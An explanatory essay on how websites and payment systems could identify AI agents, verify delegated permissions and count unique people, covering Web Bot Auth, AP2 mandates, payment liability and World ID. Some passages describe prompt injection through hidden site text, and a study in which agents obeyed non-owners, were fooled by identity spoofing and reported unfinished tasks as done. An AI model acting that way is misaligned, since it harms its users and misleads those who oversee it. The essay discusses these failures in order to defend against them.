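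CHEQ, a vendor of bot detection, reports that Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June 2026, but Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes only a test with some AI agents hosted on Google's infrastructure. CHEQ also reports that Shopify announced in May that signed agents could qualify for higher rate limits and certain actions. These benefits give operators a reason to identify themselves that the threat of being blocked does not.

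Payment networks have a stronger interest in knowing which agent is making a request, because a wrong guess can cost someone money. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, working with Cloudflare. The protocol uses HTTP Message Signatures, with different tags for an agent that is browsing and one that is paying, so a shop can show prices to the first and require more verification from the second. Visa also approves the agents that take part, so a shop gets a card network's judgement of the operator, which Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves out. That approval doesn't show that Ines wanted this particular ticket. Akamai describes Visa's protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay as sharing Web Bot Auth's goal of making automated visitors verifiable.

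The standard is at least four months behind its April 2026 deadline. The IETF approved the group's charter on 23 October 2025, with a plan to send the technical specifications for approval by the end of April 2026 and operational guidance by the end of August. The group adopted its first version of the protocol only on 1 September, according to the IETF's record of the draft, and by then had not sent it to the steering group that approves standards.

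Companies that deployed early now have to deal with the changes. The current draft requires signers to write the directory address in a new format, but Singh reported in July that at least one major verifier accepted only the old one. An operator that followed the draft exactly would have failed that verifier's check.

### Who decides which agents get in

Part of the delay came from disagreement about whether the web should have such a standard. At a meeting in Montréal less than two weeks after the charter was approved, so many people questioned the group's purpose that the chairs postponed the detailed proposals. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor worried that the result would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers" while everyone else kept evading detection.

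The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that reliable identification would let sites block anyone they wish, including competitors and dissidents. Sites that admitted only bots on an approved list could also charge licence fees for a place on it, which researchers, archivists and small companies might be unable to afford.

Supporters of signing can reply that sites already block bots clumsily. They may shut out a small operator on a shared address because of a stranger's behaviour. Nottingham argues that a separate identity would let the operator build its own reputation and keep it when changing hosts. At the Montréal meeting, Meunier likewise said that the authors wanted fair access for bots. Operators don't have to buy an identity from a central authority, since any domain can hold a directory.

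But sites may not accept a published key. An early *DRAFT Charter* said that the design should create no new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved charter softens this to taking care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". A slide from the IETF working group distinguishes choke points in access decisions, which already exist on the web, from choke points in the roots of identity, which would be new. The protocol avoids the second kind fairly well by relying on domain names. It does little about the first, because a site can let Cloudflare or another intermediary check signatures and maintain the list of allowed agents.

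Singh writes that such curated lists can hold tens of entries but not hundreds of thousands of independent operators. Many of those operators run agents from home connections or temporary cloud servers and have no stable website on which to host a directory. Singh proposes that companies host directories for them, giving each customer a separate subdomain. Only the customer would hold its secret key. Singh's own project offers this kind of service.

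The proposal would remove a technical obstacle for small operators. But a site can't tell a host with a thousand honest customers from a spammer with a thousand subdomains unless it trusts the host's checks. If sites come to trust only three or four hosts, those hosts would become gatekeepers too, though they would have a commercial reason to admit people.

Intermediaries can also block agents without using signatures. TinyFish mentions a network provider that sorts automated traffic by behaviour and planned to block agents by default, from 15 September, on pages with advertisements at newly added domains. Site owners can presumably change this setting, but many people never change defaults. If Web Bot Auth were stopped, intermediaries could still block agents, but less accurately.

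The best argument against identification is that some visitors need anonymity to do their work. Gillmor gave the example of a consumer group that sends a bot to find out what prices an ordinary shopper sees. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it special prices, which would make the test worthless even though nobody had blocked the bot. Nottingham notes that some sites already avoid showing prices to bots.

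Eric Rescorla defended anonymous browsing at the same meeting and later co-wrote the IETF draft on anonymous bot authentication. Under that scheme, an organisation called an anchor vets operators, and their anonymous credentials let the shop limit requests without singling out the price checker. The shop could still refuse everyone the anchor had approved. The draft acknowledges that bots would find it easiest to have only a few anchors, which brings back a version of the choke point. If the anchor vetted only bots, the price checker would still reveal that it was a bot.

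How harmful Web Bot Auth is will depend largely on how sites treat unsigned requests. Small operators lose little if signing earns an agent a higher limit, as at Shopify, and unsigned visitors keep the access they had. But if sites start to require signatures from anything that looks automated, operators without an accepted identity will lose access to those sites. Nothing in the draft justifies treating unsigned requests differently, but sites can still do so, and those under heavy load from crawlers have an incentive to.

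### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, rather than the operator. Those who deal with the instance could use its ID to look up related information, which might include whether the system has a safety certificate and whom to contact to shut it down. The paper compares this to aircraft IDs, which can pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also provide information about others of the same model.

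Suppose a fault makes Ines's agent order one kettle after another. With only the operator's signature, the shop can either block the operator, which would also cut off the operator's other customers, or report the problem and hope the operator finds the right agent. With an instance ID, the shop could refuse that one agent and tell the operator which one to stop. An investigator could later use the same ID to find the relevant logs.

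Web Bot Auth lets an agent add fields to a request and cover them with its signature, so an operator could easily include an instance ID and vouch for it. The shop would have to rely on the operator to assign IDs honestly, because a dishonest operator could give a faulty agent a new ID after every complaint. The shop also couldn't infer the number of customers from the number of IDs.

How long an ID should last is also unclear. If Ines's agent kept the same one for a year, shops could combine their records and follow her purchases, a risk that makes Meunier and Major wary of personal keys. An ID that changed with every errand would protect her better but give a shop no history to judge the agent by. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified when a system can have a large effect, such as by making financial transactions or contacting real people. A shop has much less need for an ID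 when an agent only reads a page about kettles.

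## Showing what a person allowed: delegated authority

Even if an airline can tell which of an operator's agents is buying a ticket, it doesn't know whether anyone told the agent to buy it. To know that, the airline needs evidence that the principal gave the agent authority to buy the ticket.

Agents often work by impersonation instead. Ines gives the agent her password, or lets it use a browser where she is already logged in, and the airline's records show only Ines. The password lets the agent do everything Ines can do. She wanted a ticket, but the agent could spend her air miles or change her email address, and she has to change the password to shut it out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) argues that delegation should replace impersonation. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard.

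A usable delegation has to settle six things.

| The delegation states | Ines's flight | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | Ines, who holds the card | Anyone can claim to have sent the agent |
| Which agent receives it | The agent with a particular public key | A thief can use a copied permission |
| What the agent may do | Buy one flight to Lisbon | The agent buys a hotel room too |
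| Up to what limit | Under $400 | The agent buys a first-class seat |
| Until when | Friday | The agent buys a flight next month |
| How to revoke it | A switch in her bank's app | Ines has to cancel the card |

### Tokens with limits

OAuth, the main standard for granting this kind of permission online, is older than today's agents. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. In outline, it works like this:

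1. The calendar sends the traveller to the airline's own login page, along with a list of the access it wants.
2. She logs in there, so the calendar never receives her password, and approves the list.
3. The airline issues an access token, a piece of data that represents this permission and usually expires.
4. The calendar attaches the token to each request, and the airline refuses anything that the token doesn't cover.

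The traveller can later revoke the calendar's token without changing her password. The calendar can keep working while she is offline, which an agent also needs to do.

Deciding what an agent's token should cover is harder. The calendar's developers knew in advance what it would request, but an agent decides what to request as it works. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Otsuka and colleagues argue that unmodified OAuth pushes developers towards two bad options. They can either let the agent reuse the user's own token, which is impersonation again, or give it an overly broad key.

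South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. Their design has three tokens. One identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. Another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which contains the limits on what the agent may do, an expiry time and a digital fingerprint of each of the other two tokens. If a thief attached Ines's delegation token to a different agent, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

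Describing an agent's limitations can matter as much as restricting its powers. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The portal gives the agent every record, including a video assessment that it can't process, and the agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested human review of the video.

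The limits can describe tasks, such as "book my trip", or resources, such as one website and one payment card. South and colleagues would use ordinary software to enforce limits on resources, because a list of permitted websites is unambiguous, and treat task descriptions mainly as guidance for the agent. This is sensible for security, but an agent limited to one travel site could still buy a hotel room there that the person didn't ask for.

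Their design also poses a privacy risk because it relies on a login provider such as Google, which could track an agent from service to service. Ines's software could instead hold a signed credential and show it directly to each service, but developers would have to rebuild some features OAuth already offers, such as renewing and revoking permissions.

According to South, existing OAuth systems work well when one organisation controls the login system and all the tools the agent uses, but less well across organisations. They also don't restrain an agent that clicks through web pages in Ines's browser, because the agent never requests a token.

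Much of this is still at the stage of asking questions. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper by Booth and colleagues. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### When one agent hires another

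Ines's agent might pass the search to a specialist flight agent, which passes the payment to a third agent. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it had. If the flight agent passes on a permission for $500, an airline that checks the whole chain should apply the lowest limit in it, which is still $400.

South describes two ways to narrow a permission as it passes along a chain. In the first, an agent asks a central server for a weaker token to give its helper. The server can enforce one policy and revoke tokens easily, but every handover has to wait for the server.

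The second approach uses tokens that an agent can restrict without contacting anyone. One kind, the macaroon, carries a check value. To add a restriction, the agent feeds the check value and the text of the restriction into a one-way function, then replaces the old value with the result before passing the token to a helper. The helper can add restrictions in the same way but can't remove one, because that would require running the function backwards. The issuing service knows the secret starting value, so it can repeat the calculation and check whether anyone has tampered with the list of restrictions.

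Under either method, narrowing the authority at each link doesn't limit total spending. If Ines's agent gives two helpers $400 each, neither has more authority than Ines granted, but together they can spend $800. To limit the total, the agent must divide the allowance between them, or somebody must keep a running total. A central server could keep that total, but a macaroon's issuer may not know that the second copy exists.

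Similarly, after Ines revokes her permission, tokens that agents have already passed on may still work until they expire. An agent that makes five requests a second could make 3,000 with a token that lasts ten minutes. South suggests limiting the number of uses as well as the time. A limit of three uses holds however fast the agent works, provided that the services accepting the token share a count of its uses.

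Otsuka and colleagues find no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the permission back to the person who gave it. As a partial remedy, South and colleagues suggest that the helper restate its limits in a structured form for the first agent or the user to approve. This leaves a useful record of how the helper interpreted them, but a dishonest helper could restate the limits correctly and then ignore them.

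An agent may also have several principals. If Ines and four friends share a travel agent in a group chat, one might allow $400 for a flight and another only $250. According to South, no popular protocol supports an agent that works for a group whose members have different permissions.

### A $390 flight and a $250 hotel

Suppose Ines lets her agent buy one flight under $400 by Friday. The agent finds a flight for $390, then tries to add a $250 hotel room, which she never mentioned.

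Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 for purchases made by AI agents. In one launch example in PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, a traveller sets a budget, and the agent coordinates flights and hotels for the traveller to approve together. The protocol records permission in mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may do. The first version had an Intent Mandate for the user's instruction and a Cart Mandate for the purchase.

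The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the permission differently. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Each starts as an open mandate, which contains only limits, if the user wants the agent to buy something in her absence. A closed mandate covers one finished purchase. If Ines is present at the end, she can simply approve the closed mandates. If she would rather leave the agent to it, the purchase goes roughly like this:

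1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists acceptable sellers and flights. The Payment Mandate lists acceptable sellers, a maximum of $399.99 and a last payment date of Friday.
2. An ordinary program, with no AI model in it, shows Ines these limits. She approves them with a fingerprint, for example, and the program signs the mandates, which contain the agent's public key.
3. The agent chooses a flight, and the seller signs a checkout for that flight at $390.
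4. The agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for this checkout.
5. Ines's wallet provider, the company that supplies her card details, checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The seller checks the flight against the list and starts the payment. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If a separate hotel company sells the room, the wallet provider rejects the payment because the company isn't on Ines's list. If one travel site sells both the flight and the room, the outcome depends more on which party makes each check. A second ticket for the same flight is even harder to stop.

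| Check | Who makes it | $390 flight | $250 hotel room | Second $390 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $400 | Wallet provider | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Seller on the list | Wallet provider and seller | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Payment by Friday | Wallet provider | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Item on the list | Seller | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Mandate not yet used | Agent; payment companies may also check | Passes | Fails | Fails |

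A per-payment spending limit would allow the hotel purchase, even though the two purchases total $640. The seller has to catch the mistake, because the Payment Mandate doesn't contain the list of flights. Relying on the company that profits from the sale is odd, but a seller that ignored the list would have weak evidence if Ines disputed the charge.

The second ticket meets every limit that Ines set for a single purchase. The specification forbids the agent from reusing the mandate unless the earlier attempt failed, but wallet providers and card networks can choose whether to reject duplicates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and suggests that ordinary code check each mandate before the agent's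 key signs it. If the operator skips this check and no wallet provider or card network looks for duplicates, Ines could pay $780.

The protocol's list of items identifies products by ID, which suits a particular pair of shoes, but Ines may not care which flight she takes. Her agent would have to list every acceptable flight in advance or leave the list out. Without a list, the seller would have no item limit to apply to the hotel room. Developers can define a new kind of limit, such as "any flight to Lisbon", but it would work only with companies that had adopted it, because a company that doesn't recognise a limit must treat the check as failed. A seller that can't tell whether a purchase fits can ask Ines to come back and approve it.

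Even the price limit can be misread. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. A company that followed the example and read the limit as dollars would turn Ines's 39,999 cents ($399.99) into $39,999.

Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, so that other companies can help shape it. Lumar (2026) found long lists of partners but no verified production use by an outside company as of 28 July. Card companies are also working on the problem through EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards and has released a draft framework for payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let merchants, card issuers and networks see what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely share today.

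### Who pays for the hotel

If the hotel charge does go through, the mandates and receipts show what Ines allowed and what the agent bought. AP2 does not handle disputes, so payment law and the card networks' rules determine who loses the $250.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a thief uses Ines's debit card and she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, she loses at most $50. This limit applies only to unauthorised transfers, which are those that someone else initiated without actual authority and that gave her no benefit. The definition generally excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave the card or its code. Under the official commentary, if that person exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable for their transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

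The commentary's examples are family members and co-workers. Software is not a "person" under the regulation, so a bank could treat the agent as Ines's tool and the payment as her own. The bank could instead treat the agent's operator as the person who made the payment, but Ines gave the operator her card details. Either way, she probably pays the $250.

She has a stronger case if an attacker manipulated the agent, because a transfer by someone who obtained the card through fraud or robbery is unauthorised. The bank could argue that this attacker never had the card and only persuaded the agent to use it.

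A mandate would give Ines a stronger argument. The law requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and a bank that had received permission for one flight could hardly claim that she had given general access to her account. But Regulation E doesn't mention such mandates, so the argument would succeed only if a court or regulator accepted it. If she had paid by credit card, a separate rule would limit her loss from unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised.

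EU law is stricter about how a payer approves a payment. For most online payments, it requires strong customer authentication, which combines two independent kinds of evidence, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The payer must also see the amount and the payee, and the approval is valid only for that amount and payee.

A closed mandate fits this rule well if Ines approves it herself, since it contains both the $390 price and the seller's name. Her fingerprint on the open mandate approves a range of prices and perhaps several sellers. A payment made while she sleeps would therefore need either an exemption, such as the one for small amounts, or a different legal arrangement, such as an agreement with her that lets the seller initiate it. Without either, the agent has to wake her to approve the payment.

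If the agent charged the hotel room without new approval, Ines would be better protected in the EU than in the US. An EU bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used her credentials doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised it. If her bank didn't require strong authentication, she bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. But if she approved a prompt on her phone that showed $250 and the hotel's name, the bank has good evidence that she authorised the payment, even if she didn't read the prompt.

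### What a valid permission can't prevent

People give agents instructions in ordinary language, which is vaguer than any mandate. "By Friday" could mean that the agent must pay by Friday or that Ines must be in Lisbon by then, and AP2's date limit covers only the payment. "Under $400" may or may not include $60 for a suitcase.

South and colleagues don't consider natural language reliable enough to enforce permissions by itself. They propose that an AI model translate the instruction into exact rules for the user to review. This gives Ines a chance to notice that the model misunderstood the date, but they concede that people may miss subtle errors. The longer the list of rules, the less likely she is to read it carefully. If she misses the error, the software will consistently enforce the wrong rule.

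People also approve prompts without reading them. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it attracts the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes in seconds, and nobody could carefully consider each one before approving it. It would be better to limit the total budget and prompt the analyst only about unusual changes. The agent could send that prompt to the analyst's phone and continue other work while it waits.

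Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a week, one of them harmful, and Ines gets a prompt to approve each one (the figures are invented). If she reads one prompt in ten, she has a 10% chance of reading the one for the harmful action. If the service prompts her only about the five actions it rates riskiest, she might read nine in ten. If the harmful action is among those five 80% of the time, her chance of reading its prompt rises to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. In the other 28% of cases, she skips the prompt or never receives one.

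A manipulated agent can also do harm without exceeding its permission. Hidden text on a travel site could lead Ines's agent to buy a $399 flight with two stopovers when a direct one costs $240. If both flights were on her list, the purchase would pass every check. AP2 leaves this risk in place and uses the limits to cap the damage, which here is an extra $159 and a longer trip. The damage is harder to cap when a permission doesn't involve money. If Ines lets an agent read and send her email, an attacker may be able to make it forward her private messages using only actions she had allowed.

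*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents with broad permissions of this kind. The agents had email accounts, file storage, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks in a live laboratory environment, sometimes as attackers. In the eleven cases the study documents, some agents obeyed people who were not their owners and had no authority over them. The researchers also found vulnerabilities to identity spoofing, in which someone poses as another person, such as the owner. The cases were chosen to illustrate failures, though the study also describes unsuccessful attempts to cause them, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

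The airline's check of the mandate doesn't help much if the agent takes orders from the wrong person, because the agent would then be using Ines's genuine permission for a stranger. Anybody can copy a display name, so operators could make it harder to pose as Ines by having the agent's software accept new instructions only with her cryptographic signature. Stopping the agent from obeying other people is more difficult, because an agent that handles email has to read what they write.

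In several of the cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed they hadn't. An agent's account is therefore weak evidence of how it used its authority. A receipt signed by the seller is better evidence because the agent can't forge it.

### Limits on the action itself

Services could focus less on identifying who is acting and more on controlling what any visitor can do. They could cap actions that could cause serious losses, ask the account holder to confirm them, and make them reversible where possible. These controls would apply equally to Ines, her agent and a thief with her password. They would also work on an undeclared agent without the service having to detect it first.

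US rules already do something like this for flights. If a customer books at least a week before departure, the airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. If Ines's agent booked the wrong day, she could cancel without proving whose mistake it was. The rule applies to airlines but not to independent travel sites, so her protection depends on where the agent bought the ticket.

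A service that relied only on such controls would make mistakes that a mandate avoids. Suppose her bank holds any payment over $300 to a new payee until she confirms it. The bank would hold the $390 flight she wanted and let through the $250 hotel room she didn't want. The cap limits how much she can lose, but the bank needs some record of her instructions to tell the two purchases apart. The cap still applies if a thief with her password pays without using a mandate, while a mandate can't help in that case.

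Making actions reversible also costs somebody money. A hotel that offers free cancellation may be left with an empty room, and a customer who changes her mind can blame her agent. Some actions, such as forwarding a private email or sending most cryptocurrency payments, can't be undone, but a service can delay them. An email provider that held unusual messages for ten minutes would give Ines time to stop one, but would also delay every legitimate message that looked unusual.

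Confirmation works only if the request reaches Ines somewhere her agent can't answer it, which rules out an emailed code if the agent reads her mail.

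## Proving that a unique person exists: personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a proposed way to count people without asking for their names. It could help the organiser of a petition or a free trial, who may not care who anyone is or whether they use an agent, as long as each person counts once. A signed permission can show that somebody sent an agent, but counting signed permissions doesn't reliably count people, because one person can make a thousand keys and sign with each of them.

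*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. First, an issuer, such as a government, a charity or a company, gives each eligible person at most one credential and makes it hard to pass on, for instance by having it expire. Second, the holder uses a different pseudonym with each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s, but using them to tell people from AI systems is a newer idea.

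A person filling in a form used to supply six facts at once, and a personhood credential supplies mainly one of them, uniqueness.

| Check | Names the person | Shows that someone is there now | Counts each person once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Yes | No | Yes, if the service keeps a record |
| Presence test, such as a CAPTCHA | No | Meant to | No |
| Age check | Not necessarily | No | No |
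| Personhood credential | No | No | Yes, for each issuer |

An age check can be just as private as a personhood credential, but one adult can pass it a thousand times.

### From enrolment to a second visit

Suppose Ines's city issues the credentials. Adler and colleagues sketch a way to do this, which in outline has five steps.

1. **Enrol.** Ines gives the city her tax number. The city checks that nobody has used that number to get a credential before, and marks it as used.
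2. **Issue.** Her phone makes a secret key and a matching public key. The city adds the public key to a list of valid keys, without recording that it is hers.
3. **Prove.** When a service asks, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds the secret key for some key on the list. The proof doesn't reveal which one.
4. **Calculate a pseudonym.** The phone combines the secret key with the service's name. Cryptographers call the result a nullifier. The proof covers this step too, so she can't invent a result.
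5. **Count.** The service stores the pseudonym. If the same one arrives again, it comes from the same credential.

An example with small numbers shows why two services can each count Ines as one person but can't match their records of her. A forum publishes the number 5 and a petition site publishes 7. Each user's phone creates a pseudonym by raising the site's number to the power of the user's secret number and taking the remainder after division by 23.

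| | Secret | Pseudonym at the forum | Pseudonym at the petition site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Tom | 9 | 11 | 15 |

If Ines tries to sign the petition twice, her phone produces 4 both times and the site rejects the second signature. If the two sites share their records, the forum has 8 and 11 and the petition site has 4 and 15, but the lists don't show whether 8 belongs with 4 or 15. The city can't help them match the numbers, because it never had anyone's secret. With numbers this small, someone could try every possible secret, so real systems use secrets more than 70 digits long.

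World ID, the largest system of this kind, works similarly. According to World DAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of the project's white paper, a developer supplies an application name and an action, and the phone calculates the pseudonym from both. One app could therefore hold ten polls and count each person once in each, without being able to link a person's votes across polls.

The mathematics behind a personhood credential hides only the credential itself. Adler and colleagues point out that a service can still recognise someone from their browser, and that a dishonest service could ask users to upload a passport by claiming they need to do so to renew the credential.

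Losing a phone is a harder problem. If the city didn't record which key was Ines's, it can't cancel the lost credential, and issuing a replacement would leave two that work. If it did record the key, it holds more information about her. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a compromise, so that Ines could get a replacement once the lost credential expired. But if each new credential has a new secret, it also produces new pseudonyms. With monthly expiry, a forum that banned her in May would not recognise her in June, and a limit of one account per person would become twelve a year, unless the forum also made old accounts expire.

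### Checking that someone is new

All of this depends on step 1, because the cryptography can't correct an issuer that enrols the same person twice. There are four main ways to check.

| Method | How someone might get a second credential | Who has trouble getting a first one |
|---|---|---|
| Government document | With a second passport or a fraudulent document | About 850 million people without official identification |
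| Biometrics | By fooling the scanner or tampering with it | People the scanner can't read, or who live far from one |
| Meeting in person | By bribing an organiser | People who can't travel or get time off |
| Vouching by acquaintances | By joining two separate social circles | Newcomers and people with few contacts |

Government identity documents are the easiest basis for personhood credentials because governments have already done most of the work of verifying identity. Many passports contain a chip with cryptographically signed data, which is much harder to forge than a photograph of the passport. Adler and colleagues note that a private issuer could also build on such documents.

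Meeting in person can show that each participant is a different person, because nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", everyone in a region gathers at the same time, and each person receives one token on the way out. Participants don't have to show a document or have their eyes scanned, but they do have to turn up, probably more than once.

Vouching also avoids documents, because an existing member confirms that a newcomer is real. This is good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that they haven't already joined, since Ines's colleagues and her old schoolfriends could each vouch for her without knowing that the other group had. These systems have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, one of the better known, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

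Biometric systems compare each newcomer's body with a record of everyone who enrolled earlier, so they need an extremely low false-match rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in every ten million comparisons. That would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which compares one face with one record. But with 18 million people already enrolled, each newcomer would face an average of 1.8 false matches, and the system would wrongly reject about five newcomers in six. At one error in a trillion comparisons, it would wrongly reject about one in 55,000, but by the time eight billion people had tried to enrol, it would have turned away around 32 million.

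This arithmetic is the best argument for scanning irises, which have far more distinguishing detail than faces. World DAO's white paper *World ID* goes further, calling iris biometrics "the only path to verify uniqueness on a global scale". That is true only if a single issuer has to cover the whole world. A city that wants to hold a vote among its residents, for example, can use the list of them it already has.

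### World ID

Tools for Humanity, co-founded by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, developed World ID. The project was called Worldcoin until 2024, after the cryptocurrency it gives to many people who sign up. People enrol at an Orb, a roughly beach-ball-sized sphere that photographs their face and both irises.

According to World, as quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb then turns the pictures into an iris code and checks that the same person hasn't enrolled before. World says the Orb next encrypts the pictures, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. *The Orb's Eye*, by Annett, Keagle and Giordano, says the code is 12,800 digits long.

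Comparing a person's iris code with everyone else's requires a record of those codes, so it can't happen entirely on the device, although World told Forrester that the entire process does. Tools for Humanity explains elsewhere that it splits the codes into fragments and protects them with multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate with data that none of them can read.

For example, the digit 7 can be split into 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17, and the last digit of that sum is the original 7. Each computer holds one of the three digits, which looks random on its own. Together, the computers can check whether a new code matches an old one without any of them seeing either code.

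World adopted this method after the cryptographer Matthew Green objected that a large collection of iris codes is valuable and risky even without names attached. The World foundation had kept the codes in one central database, according to *MPC for Iris Code Uniqueness* by TACEO, which helped build the replacement. Outside organisations now run the computers, and neither the foundation nor Tools for Humanity operates one, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. This is an improvement, but enough of those organisations acting together could still reassemble the codes, and people can't change their irises as they would a stolen password.

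Worldcoin had announced six million sign-ups by July 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported about 17.9 million people in April 2026, roughly two in every thousand worldwide. World said they came from more than 160 countries. In October it released a separate World ID app in over 150 countries. Of the app's three types of proof, only Proof of Human requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Each service chooses which level it requires, so a "verified" user on one site may have proved less than a verified user on another.

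World has been signing up partners quickly. Tinder is using World ID to show that a profile belongs to a real person, and Docusign is testing it for signatures. World also offers artists a kit for reserving concert tickets for verified humans, which is close to what Ines's ticket seller needs.

Its tool for AI agents, AgentKit, lets people link agents to their World ID. It works with the payment protocol x402, so a website can ask an agent for proof that a unique person is behind it, either alongside a small payment or instead of one. One person can link many agents, but a website can still set limits per person. Particle News' *World Launches AgentKit With Coinbase and Cloudflare’s x402 for Human‑Verified AI Agents* uses the example of one free trial per person. Under that limit, Ines would get one trial even if she sent ten agents. The agents have to be linked to her because an agent can't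 have a personhood credential of its own. As *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, an agent has no body to tie its identity to, and anyone can copy its abilities at almost no cost.

### Orders against iris scanning

Regulators have objected mostly to how World collects and keeps data, and less to the idea of verifying that each user is a unique person. Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to the scans in March 2024 after complaints, including some that World had scanned minors. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop, by which time it had scanned 8,302 people there. The commissioner argued in part that World didn't need to photograph visitors' faces, because its staff could see that the visitors were human.

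Paying people to enrol has caused just as much trouble. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred World from offering cryptocurrency for scans, reasoning that payment can interfere with free consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya, partly for the same reason. Payment is a quick way to enrol millions, but it also attracts the people who care least about the credential and would be most willing to sell it.

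In December 2024 the Bavarian regulator, which leads on World for the EU, ordered World to introduce a deletion procedure that complies with EU law. World appealed. If Ines has her iris code erased, she can enrol again as a new person, and any forum that had banned her couldn't recognise her. If World keeps enough data to prevent that, it hasn't fully erased her data. Adler and colleagues suggest a right to be forgotten as a check on issuers, but that right and a strict limit of one credential per person can't both be absolute.

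Adler and colleagues noted that regulators or courts had already lifted some restrictions on Worldcoin. Another company, the British firm Yoti, withdrew its identity app from Spanish app stores in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain* that existing users kept the app but lost updates. People who relied on a personhood credential would face the same risk if its issuer left their country.

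### The EU's wallet

People could use a government app instead of the Orb. EU law required every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is an optional phone app for official documents, such as an identity card, a driving licence or a disability certificate.

Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 EU countries would miss the deadline. By early December, a senior Latvian official expected the launch in the first half of 2027, and the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

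The wallet mainly proves legal identity, or a fact such as age, and is not automatically a personhood credential. It could become the basis for one, because governments already know who their residents are. Each service would need a stable pseudonym for each person that nobody could trace back to that person. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the signatures in the proposed design would let services and the issuing authority link a person's visits by comparing records. They recommended anonymous credentials instead. Without that change, Ines's government might be able to learn which petitions she signed.

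### The case for the credentials

The argument that Adler and colleagues make has four premises:

1. AI makes convincing fake people cheap.
2. Some services work only if they can limit what each person does.
3. A personhood credential lets them do this without learning who anyone is.
4. The alternatives either don't stop AI or reveal more about people.

The first premise looks sound for anything that happens entirely online. Software can write a persona's posts, supply its face and solve its CAPTCHAs. The size of the problem is much less certain. One estimate that Adler and colleagues cite puts the underground market for registering accounts at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year. They call for standard ways to measure fake accounts. They also assume that AI can't pass as a person offline or forge advanced cryptography. The assumption about cryptography depends on particular algorithms,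 which issuers would have to replace if someone found a weakness.

The second premise is true of votes, rations, free trials and public consultations, but not of a shop that will sell Ines's agent as many kettles as she can pay for. The limit also doesn't help when quantity is the wrong measure. Most of curl's recent security reports were accurate, so a cap on each reporter might have kept real flaws from being reported.

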